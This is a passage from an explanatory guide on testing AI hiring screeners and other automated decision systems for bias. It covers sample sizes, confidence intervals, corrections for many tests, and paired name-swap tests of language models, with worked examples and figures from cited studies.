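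Critics object that a law meant to protect people now encourages more organisations to hold people's most sensitive data. ECNL, a European civil-society organisation, argues in *AI Omnibus* that extending the exception beyond high-risk systems goes against the principles of data minimisation, necessity and proportionality, and that using sensitive data is only one of many ways to address discrimination. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch, in *The AI Omnibus*, accepts that bias detection matters but fears that using sensitive data will become a normal part of AI development. Social Europe's *The Digital Omnibus* raises a similar concern about the re-use of workers' data.

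In their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the extension in principle but asked for tighter limits. They acknowledged the added risk to the people in the test, but argued that undetected bias may pose a wider risk to everyone the system later assesses. The European Commission had proposed a weaker test of necessity, but the two bodies asked for strict necessity throughout, and the final law requires it. They also wanted to limit the exception for other AI systems to cases where the likely harm is "sufficiently serious". The final text names the kinds of harm but does not use that phrase.

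The critics are right that a team can often find a fault without sensitive data, for instance by testing whether the parser reads foreign qualifications. But those methods would not have revealed the size of the shortfall for Black women. The best answer to the privacy objection is to collect the data for a specific test and then delete them, as condition (e) requires. The employer can keep group totals to compare with later years.

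### Outcomes that nobody observes

Knowing everyone's group is enough to compare selection rates, but not true positive rates. Those also require knowing how many applicants were qualified, and the employer learns how well people do the job only if it hires them. Everyone with a performance record got past the screener, unless a recruiter overruled it. A true positive rate calculated from these records would therefore be close to 100% for every group, however many qualified people the screener had rejected. Lenders have the same problem, because they cannot observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

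Pfohl and colleagues show that the missing outcomes can be estimated from employees with similar CVs if selection depended only on information in the CV. The relationship between CVs and performance among employees should then also hold for rejected applicants. But interviewers also judge things that the CV does not show. Someone hired despite a weak CV may be unusually capable, so other people with the same CV would tend to do worse. If the cut-off is strict, there may also be no employees with CVs like those the screener rejects.

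A more reliable method is to have experts read a random sample of applications, including rejected ones, without seeing the screener's decision or the applicant's identity. Suppose they read 200 applications from each of four sets:

| | Applicants | Read by experts | Found qualified | Each one represents | Estimated number qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women, shortlisted | 200 | 200 | 120 | 1 | 120 |
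| Black women, rejected | 800 | 200 | 30 | 4 | 120 |
| White women, shortlisted | 1,200 | 200 | 120 | 6 | 720 |
| White women, rejected | 2,800 | 200 | 20 | 14 | 280 |

The estimated true positive rate is 120 ÷ 240 = 50% for Black women and 720 ÷ 1,000 = 72% for white women. The screener therefore misses half of the qualified Black women and 28% of the qualified white women.

The sample deliberately includes a larger share of Black women than the applicant pool does, which statisticians call oversampling. In a random sample of 800 applications from these 5,000 women, only about 160 would have come from Black women, instead of 400. The tester must then reweight the results, counting each application as the number of people it represents. Without the weights, the rates would be 120 ÷ 150 = 80% and 120 ÷ 140 = 86%, a gap of six points instead of 22. Large weights also magnify mistakes, since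 misjudging one rejected white woman's application changes the estimate by 14 people.

Unlike oversampling, copying a small group's records adds no new information about the group. If a team copies 30 applications ten times, it still has evidence about only 30 people, although a statistical test that ignores the copying would treat them as 300.

Most employers can afford expert review, but experts can judge only who looks qualified on paper, and they may share the prejudices of the people whose decisions trained the screener. At least two experts should judge each application independently. They also need a sound definition of "qualified", because a bad one would undermine the test, just as using costs as the target undermined the hospital software.

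Randomly admitting some of the people a system rejects gives better evidence. The employer could interview a random 5% of the applicants the screener rejects. That would add about 353 interviews a year, including about 40 with Black women, and the employer could select Black women at a higher rate if 40 were too few. If it hired the candidates who interviewed well, it would eventually learn how some of the rejected applicants perform on the job. In hiring, a mistake wastes little more than the time spent on an interview. A lender that approves rejected applicants at random may push some of them into debt they cannot repay, so it should offer only small loans and exclude applicants who are obviously high-risk. A hospital should never deny patients urgent care at random to test a triage system, but it can give an extra examination to a random sample of the patients the system classifies as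 safe.

If neither method is possible, the team can calculate bounds, the lowest and highest values that the missing outcomes allow. Suppose it knows only that 120 of the 200 shortlisted Black women were qualified. If none of the 800 rejected Black women were qualified, the true positive rate would be 100%. If all of them were, it would be 120 ÷ 920, or 13%. This range is too wide to show whether the system is biased, but it shows how little the team can learn from its records.

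Assumptions can narrow the range. If between 5% and 20% of rejected applicants are qualified, the true positive rate is between 43% and 75% for Black women and between 56% and 84% for white women. These ranges overlap, so the result is inconclusive. If the team also assumes that the percentage of rejected applicants who are qualified is the same in both groups, the true positive rate for Black women is about 9 to 13 percentage points lower across the whole 5% to 20% range. The team should report that assumption with the result, because the conclusion depends on it.

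### When synthetic cases help

Synthetic cases are invented or computer-generated records. They help test how the software treats a particular input, especially one that is rare among real applicants. For example, the employer could create 200 CVs in the format that assistive software produces and check whether the parser extracts the right dates. The employer knows the correct dates because it wrote the CVs, and the test exposes no real applicant's data.

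They are much less useful for estimating how groups fare in reality. Suppose the team lacks enough Black women's CVs, so it copies white women's CVs and changes the names. The test can show whether the screener reacts to the names. But the two sets of CVs are otherwise identical, so the test cannot detect harm from a rule about career gaps or postcodes that affects Black women more often.

A program that generates CVs from past data has a similar weakness. If it was trained on only 30 Black women's CVs, it can produce 1,000 more, but it has no information about the kinds of career missing from those 30. If the team also makes up which candidates are qualified, the true positive rate will largely reflect the team's assumptions. Before using synthetic cases to compare groups, the team should check them against real ones and record every difference between the groups that it built in or left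 out.

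## Sample sizes and statistics for small groups

A test can miss a large gap when a group has too few people, even if the records are complete and accurate. The team should therefore work out how many people it needs before looking at any results.

### How many people a test needs

A fair screener will rarely shortlist two groups at exactly the same rate, because each year's applicants differ by chance. A significance test checks whether a gap is larger than chance differences usually are. The team sets two probabilities in advance. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of a false alarm when no real gap exists. The power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a real gap of a given size. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is roughly:

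n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% significance level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many people.

Suppose the employer wants to tell a selection rate of 30% from one of 24%, where the impact ratio falls to 0.8. It needs 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.18) ÷ 0.0036, or about 860 people in each group. If it makes twelve such comparisons, a perfectly fair screener could have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Bonferroni's method keeps that chance to at most 5% by dividing the 5% among the comparisons, so each is tested at the 0.42% level. That raises z₁ to 2.87 and the number of people needed to about 1,500 per group.

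Comparing true positive rates requires more data because only qualified people count. Detecting a difference between rates of 80% and 70% takes about 290 qualified people per group. If a quarter of applicants are qualified, the employer needs about 1,160 applicants from each group, and someone has to judge which of them are qualified.

A larger comparison group reduces the number of people needed from the smaller group, but only up to a point. The employer has four white women for every Black woman. At that ratio, it could tell 30% from 24% with about 510 Black women and 2,050 white women. However many more white women it added, it would still need at least about 400 Black women.

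The team can also turn the formula round and calculate the minimum detectable gap for the people it has. These figures assume selection rates near 30%, a 5% significance level and 80% power:

| People in the group | Gap detectable against a group of the same size | Gap detectable against a far larger group |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 33 points | 23 points |
| 60 | 23 points | 17 points |
| 100 | 18 points | 13 points |
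| 300 | 10 points | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 4,000 | 3 points | 2 points |

### How quickly groups become too small

Few datasets include enough people from the narrow groups that a careful team wants to examine. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. The set includes 2,689 women, 620 of them over 80, but only six of those 620 are Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 groups defined by sex, age and ethnicity have fewer than 25 people.

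The artificial patient data that Roy and colleagues built for KAISEN had the same problem. They divided patients by 15 attributes, such as income and insurance, and by three pairs of attributes. The median group had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. If a quarter of a group of 308 have the disease, a comparison of true positive rates with another group of that size can detect only gaps of about 21 percentage points. Detecting a five-point gap would take about 1,320 patients with the disease in each group. (These figures come from the formula, because KAISEN's own are inconsistent: its text gives 80% power for 8,000 patients per group, and its table gives 73%.)

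The size of a gap was a poor guide to whether it was statistically significant. The average gap by race was 27 points and was significant for 11 of the 16 diseases, while the gap by food security was 19 points and was significant for all 16. The smallest racial group had about nine patients with the disease, whereas the smaller food-security group had 123. The researchers did not test some of the largest gaps for significance, which averaged 70 points for race combined with insurance, because they had not set a minimum group size in advance.

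Real hospital records show the same pattern. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) compares two models that predict deaths in intensive care, looking for groups in which one model ranks patients much better than the other. With about 50,000 test patients, 75% of the groups defined by one attribute were large enough for an adequate test, compared with 31% of those defined by two attributes and none of those defined by three.

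The minimum group size for a useful test also depends on how selective the system is. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated the smallest number of rejections in a group that would count as evidence against a system. If the system rejects 30% of people overall, six rejections in a group of ten are enough. If it rejects half, nine of the ten must be rejected. If it rejects 90%, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, because the chance of 35 people all being rejected under equal treatment is 2.5% (0.9³⁵). For the American health programme that automatically put forward only the top 3% of patients, a similar calculation gives a minimum group size of about 120.

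### Why "no significant difference" is not a pass

Suppose 60 Black women apply for one type of job and the screener shortlists 12 of them (20%), compared with 30% of a much larger reference group. This difference is not significant at the 5% level, so a hurried team might report that it found no evidence of bias.

That would be misleading, because the 95% confidence interval for a rate of 12 out of 60 runs from about 12% to 32%. (Intervals calculated this way should contain the true rate in 95% of tests.) Against a reference rate of 30%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.4 to slightly above 1. The screener may be shortlisting Black women at less than half the reference rate, or at the same rate. If the true rate were 20%, a test of this size would miss the gap about two times in three.

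The usual textbook interval, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable for small groups. If none of eight people reach the shortlist, it runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the rate is known exactly. The Wilson interval, which Sutariya and Petersen use in their meval software, runs from 0% to 32%. Ferrara and colleagues use a Bayesian method whenever fewer than 30 people were selected or rejected, either in the group or outside it. They start by treating all rates as equally plausible, update that assumption with the observed counts, and take the middle 95% of the resulting probability distribution. For 12 out of 60, this gives almost the same interval as Wilson's.

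Small samples can also make a group look worse than it is. Sutariya and Petersen warn against comparing expected calibration error between groups of different sizes, since it tends to be larger in small samples even when the scores are equally good. Suppose exactly 30% of people in a score band are qualified, as their scores predict. The observed share will typically be about 11 points away from 30% in a sample of ten people, compared with about one point in a sample of 1,000. The software offers a version of the measure that corrects for sample size.

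A report should therefore give the number of people, the interval and the minimum detectable gap next to every result. In KAISEN, the gap by age averaged 11 points and was not significant for any disease. A reader who wasn't told that the minimum detectable gap was 33 points could easily conclude that the models treated all ages alike.

### Three verdicts

The team can reach a verdict by comparing the interval for the gap with its tolerance:

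- **Within tolerance:** the whole interval lies within the tolerance.
- **Outside tolerance:** the whole interval lies beyond it.
- **Inconclusive:** the interval includes both acceptable and unacceptable gaps.

Here are four results for the fictional employer, with a tolerance of five percentage points:

| Comparison | Observed gap | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 2.8 points | 1.0 to 4.6 | Within tolerance |
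| Black women and white women | 10 points | 7.1 to 12.9 | Outside tolerance |
| Applicants aged 50 or over and those aged 30 to 49 | 7 points | 4.0 to 10.0 | Inconclusive |
| The 60 Black women and the reference group | 10 points | −2 to 18 | Inconclusive |

The gap between women and men is statistically significant, because its interval excludes zero, but it is still within tolerance.

The employer counted all of last year's applications, so the earlier finding that the screener exceeded the limit that year still holds. The result for older applicants doesn't contradict it, because the interval concerns whether the screener would also exceed the limit with a new set of similar applicants. The employer should still take the action it promised, but it would need stronger evidence to show that the product generally breaks the limit.

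Tang and colleagues show how much a test's result can depend on the tolerance. They re-examined the COMPAS risk scores and found that the high-risk label was more often correct for Black defendants than for white ones. With 90% confidence, the gap was at least 2.5 percentage points. This would be a violation with a tolerance of one point, but their test finds no violation with a tolerance of three. The latter result does not show that the gap is below three points, because 2.5 points is only a lower limit and the gap could be larger.

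A small group can still give a clear result if the gap is large enough. In the same data, the label was at least 12 points less reliable for white women over 45, a group of only 27, than for defendants overall. But Tang and colleagues did not adjust these intervals for the number of groups they examined.

### Reversing the burden of proof

Unlike an ordinary significance test, a test of whether a system stays within tolerance starts from the assumption that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance. The system passes only if the data rule that out. Medical researchers use the same approach, called a non-inferiority test, to check that a cheaper treatment is not much worse than the standard one.

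The sample-size formula stays the same except that the team divides by the square of the difference between the true gap and the tolerance, rather than the square of the gap itself. If both groups truly have a rate of 30%, showing that the gap is under five points takes about 1,320 people per group. If the true rates are 30% and 28%, the system is still acceptable, but the test needs about 3,600 people per group. With its 1,000 Black women and 4,000 white women, the employer would have an 87% chance of passing a screener with no gap, but only a 47% chance of passing one with a two-point gap.

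Requiring every group to pass takes even larger samples. With twelve groups and 80% power for each, a perfectly fair screener would pass all twelve tests only about 7% of the time if the tests were independent. To raise that to 80%, the employer would need about 2,800 people in every group. A team should therefore reserve the reversed test for the groups and harms that matter most.

Under the reversed test, a system no longer benefits from a lack of data. Himmelreich and colleagues point out that the ordinary test lets a developer avoid a finding of bias by collecting little data about a group. They looked for this incentive by training models on growing portions of standard datasets, but it did not appear. Fairness scores generally rose with more data, partly because the models improved. But more data do not improve a finished product. They only make an employer that tests it more likely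 to find a fault, so the employer still has an incentive to collect little data.

Tang and colleagues' method tests whether a gap exceeds the tolerance, so it does not reverse the burden of proof. They say that developing a reversed version sensitive enough for early warnings is an open technical problem. For selection rates, though, the employer can check whether the upper end of the interval is below five points.

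### Correcting for many tests

Bonferroni's method guards against even one false alarm, which makes it likely to miss real gaps when there are many groups. The meval software uses a slightly less strict version, the Holm–Bonferroni method. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first failure. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no real gap.)

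The Benjamini–Hochberg method accepts some false alarms but limits their share among the groups it flags. It has four steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each one a limit: its rank, divided by the number of tests, times the share of false flags the team will accept.
3. Find the last p-value that is at or below its limit.
4. Flag that group and every group before it in the list.

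Suppose the employer tests twelve groups and accepts a 5% share of false flags. The five smallest p-values are:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0042 | 0.0083 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.0042 | 0.0125 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.0042 | 0.0167 |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.0042 | 0.0208 |

Bonferroni's method flags two groups. Benjamini–Hochberg flags four, including the third, which exceeds its own limit but is flagged because the fourth meets its limit. Without correction, the employer would have flagged all five.

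The guarantee depends on how the p-values are related. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès prove that it holds in large samples when the groups do not overlap or when the outcome is yes or no. The proof also assumes that the reference rate is known, but an employer normally estimates it from the same data. In their experiments on census data, the share of false flags stayed below its target even when some of these conditions failed.

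They also applied the method to COMPAS, looking for groups whose false positive rate was at least five percentage points above average. It flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, and among Black defendants the high rates were concentrated among the young. Comparing only Black and white defendants would have missed the role of age.

The 5% in Benjamini–Hochberg is an average over many audits, so a particular audit that flags one group may be wrong about it. The method also does not show that unflagged groups are safe. Cherian and Candès consider it worse to wrongly certify a group as safe than to wrongly flag one, so they use a stricter standard for certification.

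No correction can help if the p-values are wrong to begin with, which is common in tiny groups. In Adu Bonsu's simulations, the test falsely reported a difference in 61% of groups of 25 people. Results were much more reliable in groups of around 200.

In simulations by Tang and colleagues, a more sensitive test found more of the groups whose gaps exceeded the tolerance but also raised more false alarms. They divided 1,000 simulated people into 26 groups of about 38 and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg method. When every group's gap was exactly at the tolerance, their most sensitive test wrongly flagged at least one group in 90% of audits, compared with 5% for their cautious test. When every group's gap was moderately beyond the tolerance, the most sensitive test found 46% of the groups, compared with 12% for the cautious test.

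### Bounds that hold for every group at once

An ordinary 95% interval is valid for a group chosen in advance. If the team looks through 100 intervals and picks the most alarming, the true gap in that group is probably smaller than it appears. Cherian and Candès solve this by calculating limits that are valid for all groups together:

1. Measure the gap in every group, using records that played no part in training the system.
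2. Draw a new sample of the same size from those records, allowing the same record to appear more than once. Statisticians call this a bootstrap sample.
3. Measure every gap again and note how far it has moved. Scale these movements by group size, so that the wild swings of tiny groups do not swamp the rest.
4. Record the largest scaled movement in any group.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 hundreds of times, and find the value that the largest movement stays below 95% of the time.
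6. Use that value to set a margin for every group, with wider margins for smaller groups.

The margin allows for the largest error in any group, so the team can look at all the results, choose the worst one and still trust its limit. The method also works for infinitely many groups, such as every possible age range, as long as their definitions are fairly simple.

The guarantee assumes that the records are independent and come from the population the team cares about. If one person submits 30 applications, treating them as coming from 30 people makes the margins too narrow. It is also exact only in large samples. In simulations, limits that should have held 90% of the time held only 81% to 87% of the time with 100 or 200 records, and 88% to 91% with 1,600.

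Low statistical power is a more common problem than false confidence. In one simulation, the method confirmed only 15% of the groups that truly met the standard with 100 records, compared with 74% with 1,600. The employer should therefore leave out groups it has no reason to examine, since each additional group can widen the margins for the others.

### Finding groups in one half and confirming in the other

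A simpler approach is to split the data at random. The team searches one half for groups with large gaps, writes down the few it wants to pursue, and tests only those on the other half. It then has to correct for perhaps three tests instead of a thousand. Sutariya and Petersen say that choosing groups after seeing the results and testing them on the same data is like inventing a hypothesis to fit the findings.

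With half its data, the employer would have 500 Black women and 2,000 white women for the second test. If the gap were again ten points, the interval would run from 6 to 14 points, compared with 7.1 to 12.9 for the full data. The verdict would still be "outside tolerance". But splitting a group of 60 would leave 30 people in each half, too few to find or confirm anything but a very large gap.

The two halves must be independent, so all of one person's applications should go in the same half. Otherwise, a chance feature of that person's CV can contribute to the same gap in both halves and make it seem confirmed. A random split of one year's applications also cannot show whether a gap was peculiar to that year. Where possible, the employer should search last year's applications for gaps and check any it finds against this year's, provided the software has not changed.

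A search for the groups with the largest gaps can be unreliable. Adu Bonsu ranked 158 patient groups on one part of the data, and the ranking had almost no relation to the size of the gaps in another part (a correlation of 0.03). A team should therefore treat the top-ranked groups as candidates for further testing.

The choice of test also affects which gaps the search can find. *FairTree* (2026) compared two tests on simulated data. A permutation test shuffles the group labels many times to see how large a gap chance alone can produce. It had almost no power to find moderate gaps in this search. A fluctuation test, which checks whether errors shift systematically as an attribute changes, did much better, even when the smaller group made up only 20% of the sample.

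### Borrowing strength from larger groups

The team can combine a small group's results with what it knows about related groups. How the screener treats older applicants, and how it treats women, is some evidence of how it treats older women, even if few older women apply. Statisticians call this borrowing strength.

A simple version takes a weighted average:

estimate = w × the group's own rate + (1 − w) × the rate predicted from related groups

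w = T² ÷ (T² + S²)

S is the standard error of the group's own rate, and T is how far groups' true rates typically differ from the prediction. The smaller the group, the larger S is, and the further the estimate moves from the group's own rate towards the prediction. This shift adds some bias but greatly reduces random error, which usually makes the estimates more accurate on average.

Herlihy and colleagues use a more flexible regression. They predict each group's result from its attributes, such as age and sex, and from every combination of them. A penalty keeps the effects of combinations small unless the data support them. On hospital and speech-recognition data, this method was considerably more accurate than measuring each group separately, especially for groups of fewer than 25 people.

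But the method can hide the problem that an intersectional test is supposed to find. In the earlier example, 60 Black women had a selection rate of 20%. Suppose the other groups in that type of job have the employer's usual rates of 30% for white men, 30% for white women and 34% for Black men. White women do as well as white men, and Black men do four points better, so a simple model would predict 34% for Black women. If T is four percentage points, w is 0.3 and the estimate becomes 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 34 = 29.8%, which shrinks the gap between Black women and white men from ten percentage points to 0.2.

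The model fails here because it assumes that large departures from the pattern are rare, and the rate for Black women is one. With 1,000 Black women, w would rise to 0.88 and the estimate to 21.7%, making the gap obvious again. The team should always publish a group's own rate and interval next to the model's estimate, and should never use the model alone to declare a small group safe when the feared harm comes from a combination of attributes.

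### What to do when a result is inconclusive

When a result is inconclusive, testers should decide what to do next. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating the group as unresolved. More data can help. In the paper's simulations, the test confirmed a 15-point gap in 9% of runs with five people in the relevant group and in 95% of runs with 120.

The first option is to collect more data, if that can be done in a reasonable time. Suppose 60 Black women apply for the job each year and the reference group is far larger. Detecting a ten-point gap would take about 130 of them, or a little over two years, and a six-point gap would take about 400, or nearly seven years, during which the screener might keep rejecting people unfairly. The employer should do this calculation before promising to "keep monitoring" the problem.

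Pooling is often faster. The employer can combine data from several years or sites, or ask the provider for results from other customers. This works only if the gap is likely to be roughly the same in each source. Combining different groups is riskier, and Herlihy and colleagues criticise the common practice of merging small groups into an "other" category.

If a group's sample will always be too small, the team needs another kind of evidence. It can run paired tests or examine how the system makes decisions, for example by checking whether it penalises career gaps or fails to recognise certain qualifications.

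Until the question is settled, the employer can restrict the system's use. For the job with 60 Black applicants, recruiters could read every application without seeing the score. They should do this for all applicants for that job, since a separate process for Black women would itself treat people differently because of their group. The employer should also set a date to review the restriction, so that the question does not stay open indefinitely.

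## Paired tests that change only who the person appears to be

A paired test submits the same case twice, changing only an identity cue. It can supply evidence of bias even when a group has few real applicants. If a screener keeps shortlisting a CV from "Emily Walsh" and rejecting the identical CV from "Lakisha Washington", the name must be the reason.

### From job adverts to language models

Researchers adopted this method because ordinary employment data could not show whether employers discriminate. Employers know things about applicants that surveys do not record, so a gap in hiring might reflect those things. Some researchers therefore sent matched pairs of people to real interviews. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, explain that this is unreliable because the two people in a pair always differ in more than race and, knowing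 the purpose of the study, may behave differently in front of employers. Training them is also expensive, so researchers could afford only a few pairs. Written applications avoid these problems. British researchers had used them since 1970, but only in small studies.

Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job adverts in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious CVs. They assigned names at random, so the same CV could have a white-sounding or a Black-sounding name. CVs with white-sounding names got one callback for about every ten sent, and those with Black-sounding names got one for about every 15. A white-sounding name brought as many extra callbacks as eight more years of experience. A better CV raised callbacks by 30% for white-sounding names but by much less for Black-sounding names, so a test that used only weak CVs would have understated the gap.

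For *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers* (2021), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US employers. Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points, and the gap varied widely between companies. According to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes field experiments, applicants over 40 in the same experiment were 0.6 points less likely to get a reply, while membership of an LGBTQ+ club and gender-neutral pronouns made no significant difference.

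Paired tests can be controlled more tightly on software than on employers. An employer who received two identical CVs under different names would notice, so field experiments have to send different CVs and rely on random assignment of the names. Screening software that assesses each application separately can be given the same CV twice with only the name changed, and testing a thousand more pairs takes little extra work.

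### What the pairs can and cannot show

A paired test checks for different treatment, so it cannot detect an unfair rule that applies equally to everyone. If a system deducts points for career gaps, for example, both versions of the CV lose the same number of points.

A paired test, used alongside group totals, can help find the cause of a gap. The fictional employer's screener shortlisted 20% of Black women and 30% of white women. Suppose the team resubmits the 1,000 Black women's applications with white women's names and changes nothing else. If the screener still shortlists 20%, the names don't explain the gap, and the team should look at other differences between the two groups' CVs. If it shortlists 26%, the names account for six of the gap's ten percentage points.

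The method also helps when a group is small. For the job that attracts 60 Black women a year, the employer could put Black women's names on 400 existing CVs in an afternoon, instead of waiting nearly seven years for that many applications. Because the tester chooses the names, nobody has to ask real applicants for their ethnicity.

Pairing also reduces the number of cases a test needs, because differences in quality between CVs cancel out. With the same significance level and power as before, the number of pairs is roughly:

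n = (z₁ + z₂)² × share of pairs with different decisions ÷ gap²

If the two versions get different decisions in 6% of pairs, detecting a two-point gap takes 7.85 × 0.06 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,180 pairs. Detecting the same gap between real applicants, with selection rates of 30% and 28%, would take about 8,100 people in each group. A test that puts a thousand names on ten CVs still covers only ten CVs, so adding names cannot make up for a narrow choice of CVs.

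### Building the pairs

The team first chooses its base cases, the CVs it will copy. Real applications with the names removed are best, because invented CVs may lack the odd formats and gaps of real ones. The base cases should cover every type of job and range from weak to strong, with plenty near the cut-off of 70, where a small penalty can change the decision.

The team should also include some pairs that differ in qualifications, because a screener that ignored qualifications or shortlisted everybody would pass a test that changes only the name. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected 186 job adverts and generated CVs that met exactly the required qualifications. They then removed some required qualifications or added some that the advert listed as preferred, so they knew which CV was stronger. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the stronger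 CV in 96% of pairs, but the models tested often failed to declare a tie between equally qualified candidates.

The result of a paired test can depend on which cue signals the person's identity. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three language models. They signalled race through first names, African American dialect, earlier conversations or a plain statement of the user's race. Different lists of Black names changed the answers in almost the same way (a correlation of 0.99), but dialect and the other cues had much less similar effects (0.49). Names generally showed little or no average gap between Black and white users, while dialect and plain statements often did. For GPT-5.2's legal advice, which group did better depended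 on the cue. A test that uses only names can therefore miss bias that another cue would reveal.

Real applications contain many cues to a person's identity, including pronouns, clubs and colleges. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) removed the names from CVs and added membership of a college alumni group. Models favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges over those linked to Georgetown or Emory, although the colleges had been chosen for similar standing and location. Removing names from CVs may therefore not prevent different treatment. But a college can also suggest prestige, and a name can suggest social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for the effect of social class by comparing callbacks for each name with the typical education of mothers who chose it, and found little relationship.

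Each group needs a pool of names, because a single name may have associations of its own. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) used at least 670 different full names for each combination of sex and ethnicity. The team should also check that the cues signal the intended group. Bertrand and Mullainathan asked people in Chicago to guess the race of each applicant, and dropped "Maurice" and "Jerome" because many people did not perceive them as Black names. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the ethnic group, the models were right for at least 98.5% of the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions but for only 8% of the white ones, where they mostly answered that they could not tell. A test meant to compare Black and white applicants may therefore compare Black applicants with applicants of unknown ethnicity.

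Finally, every CV should appear with names from every group, a design called full crossing. An incomplete design can easily mislead. In a side experiment in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found that applications with Black names averaged 3.01 out of five, while those with white names averaged 3.43. This looked like a serious penalty, but the schedule had accidentally put Black names on weaker applications. When the researchers gave every application the same number of names from each group, the averages were 3.23 for Black names and 3.17 for white names.

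### Format, order and repeats

A screener may return a yes or no, a score, a ranking or a choice between two candidates, and some of these formats reveal more than others. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) compared six formats on 210 CVs for 14 jobs, with four language models making each judgment 20 times. Of the six, scores from 0 to 100 responded most reliably when a CV gained or lost several qualifications. For a software engineering job, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 after the CV lost three required qualifications, but the model still shortlisted it every time. A paired test that changes only the name could therefore miss a penalty of that size if it records only yes-or-no decisions.

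The same score can also mean different things from different models. The cut-off that best matched a model's yes-or-no answers ranged from 53 to 73 across models. The employer should therefore test the cut-off it uses, and analyse both the scores and the resulting shortlist.

If a screener compares candidates side by side, their order affects which one it picks. In *Can AI Judge You?*, all four models picked the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second. When it came first, two of the models picked it less than half the time. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the first candidate in a list of four had an advantage. Testers cannot assume which position helps, so they should present each pair in both orders and, in longer lists, put each group in every position equally often.

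Language models can also give different answers to an identical request, even at settings meant to prevent this. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite measurements of six models used for medical decisions. Repeating a request changed the decision in 2.5% to 23.7% of cases, depending on the model. If 8% of pairs get different decisions when the name is changed, and 8% also do when the same request is repeated, the name may have had no effect.

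An experiment by Keita and colleagues shows why paired tests must also compare repeated answers to the same request. They asked GPT-4o-mini to suggest jobs for male and female versions of eight CVs. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the male and female lists overlapped by 0.527, and two answers to exactly the same request overlapped by 0.517. Without the second figure, the first could be mistaken for evidence that the model steers men and women towards different jobs.

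For the same reason, a single pair is weak evidence. One model in *Can AI Judge You?* gave a CV 55 points under the name "Pooja Nadar" and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy", surnames from different caste categories. Other pairs differed in the opposite direction, and the study found no significant overall effect of surname. Testers can reduce this noise by averaging several answers. Young and Matthews also used the same random seed, a number that controls the model's random choices, for both versions in each pair.

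### McNemar's test

Most pairs get the same decision for both versions, so they reveal nothing about which group the screener favours. McNemar's test therefore uses only the pairs with different decisions:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

Here b is the number of pairs in which only the white-named version succeeds, and c is the number in which only the Black-named version does. If the names had no effect, b and c should be about equal, like the numbers of heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

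Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used this test on 14 language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. Each model decided whether to invite candidates to a telephone interview, in 24,024 pairs based on about 6,000 real job adverts. GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, gave both versions the same decision in 22,628 pairs. It accepted only the white-named version in 953 pairs and only the Black-named version in 443, a difference of 510. The test statistic is therefore (510 − 1)² ÷ 1,396 = 185.6, far too large for chance to explain.

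The gap is 510 ÷ 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. Each advert supplied four pairs, which are not fully independent, so Gao and colleagues also resampled whole adverts and got a 95% interval of 1.8 to 2.4 points. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected Black-named candidates roughly a quarter more often than white-named ones. The gap may seem small when measured by the impact ratio, which is about 0.98, because the model accepted 91% of all candidates.

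The test is much less informative when few pairs differ. If an employer found only 20 such pairs, with 14 favouring white names and six favouring Black names, the result would be (8 − 1)² ÷ 20 = 2.45. That is not statistically significant, although the true gap could still be large.

McNemar's test can also miss a problem that affects both groups equally. With GPT-oss-120b, 1,382 pairs favoured the white name and 1,421 the Black one, which is not a significant gap, but the decision changed in almost 12% of pairs. Particular names may have mattered, or the model may have been inconsistent. Gao and colleagues assumed that each model always gave the same answer to the same request, so we can't tell from their counts which explanation is right. Either way, an applicant's chances seem to have depended on something other than qualifications, so the team should report the share of changed decisions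 as well as the gap.

### What the audits found

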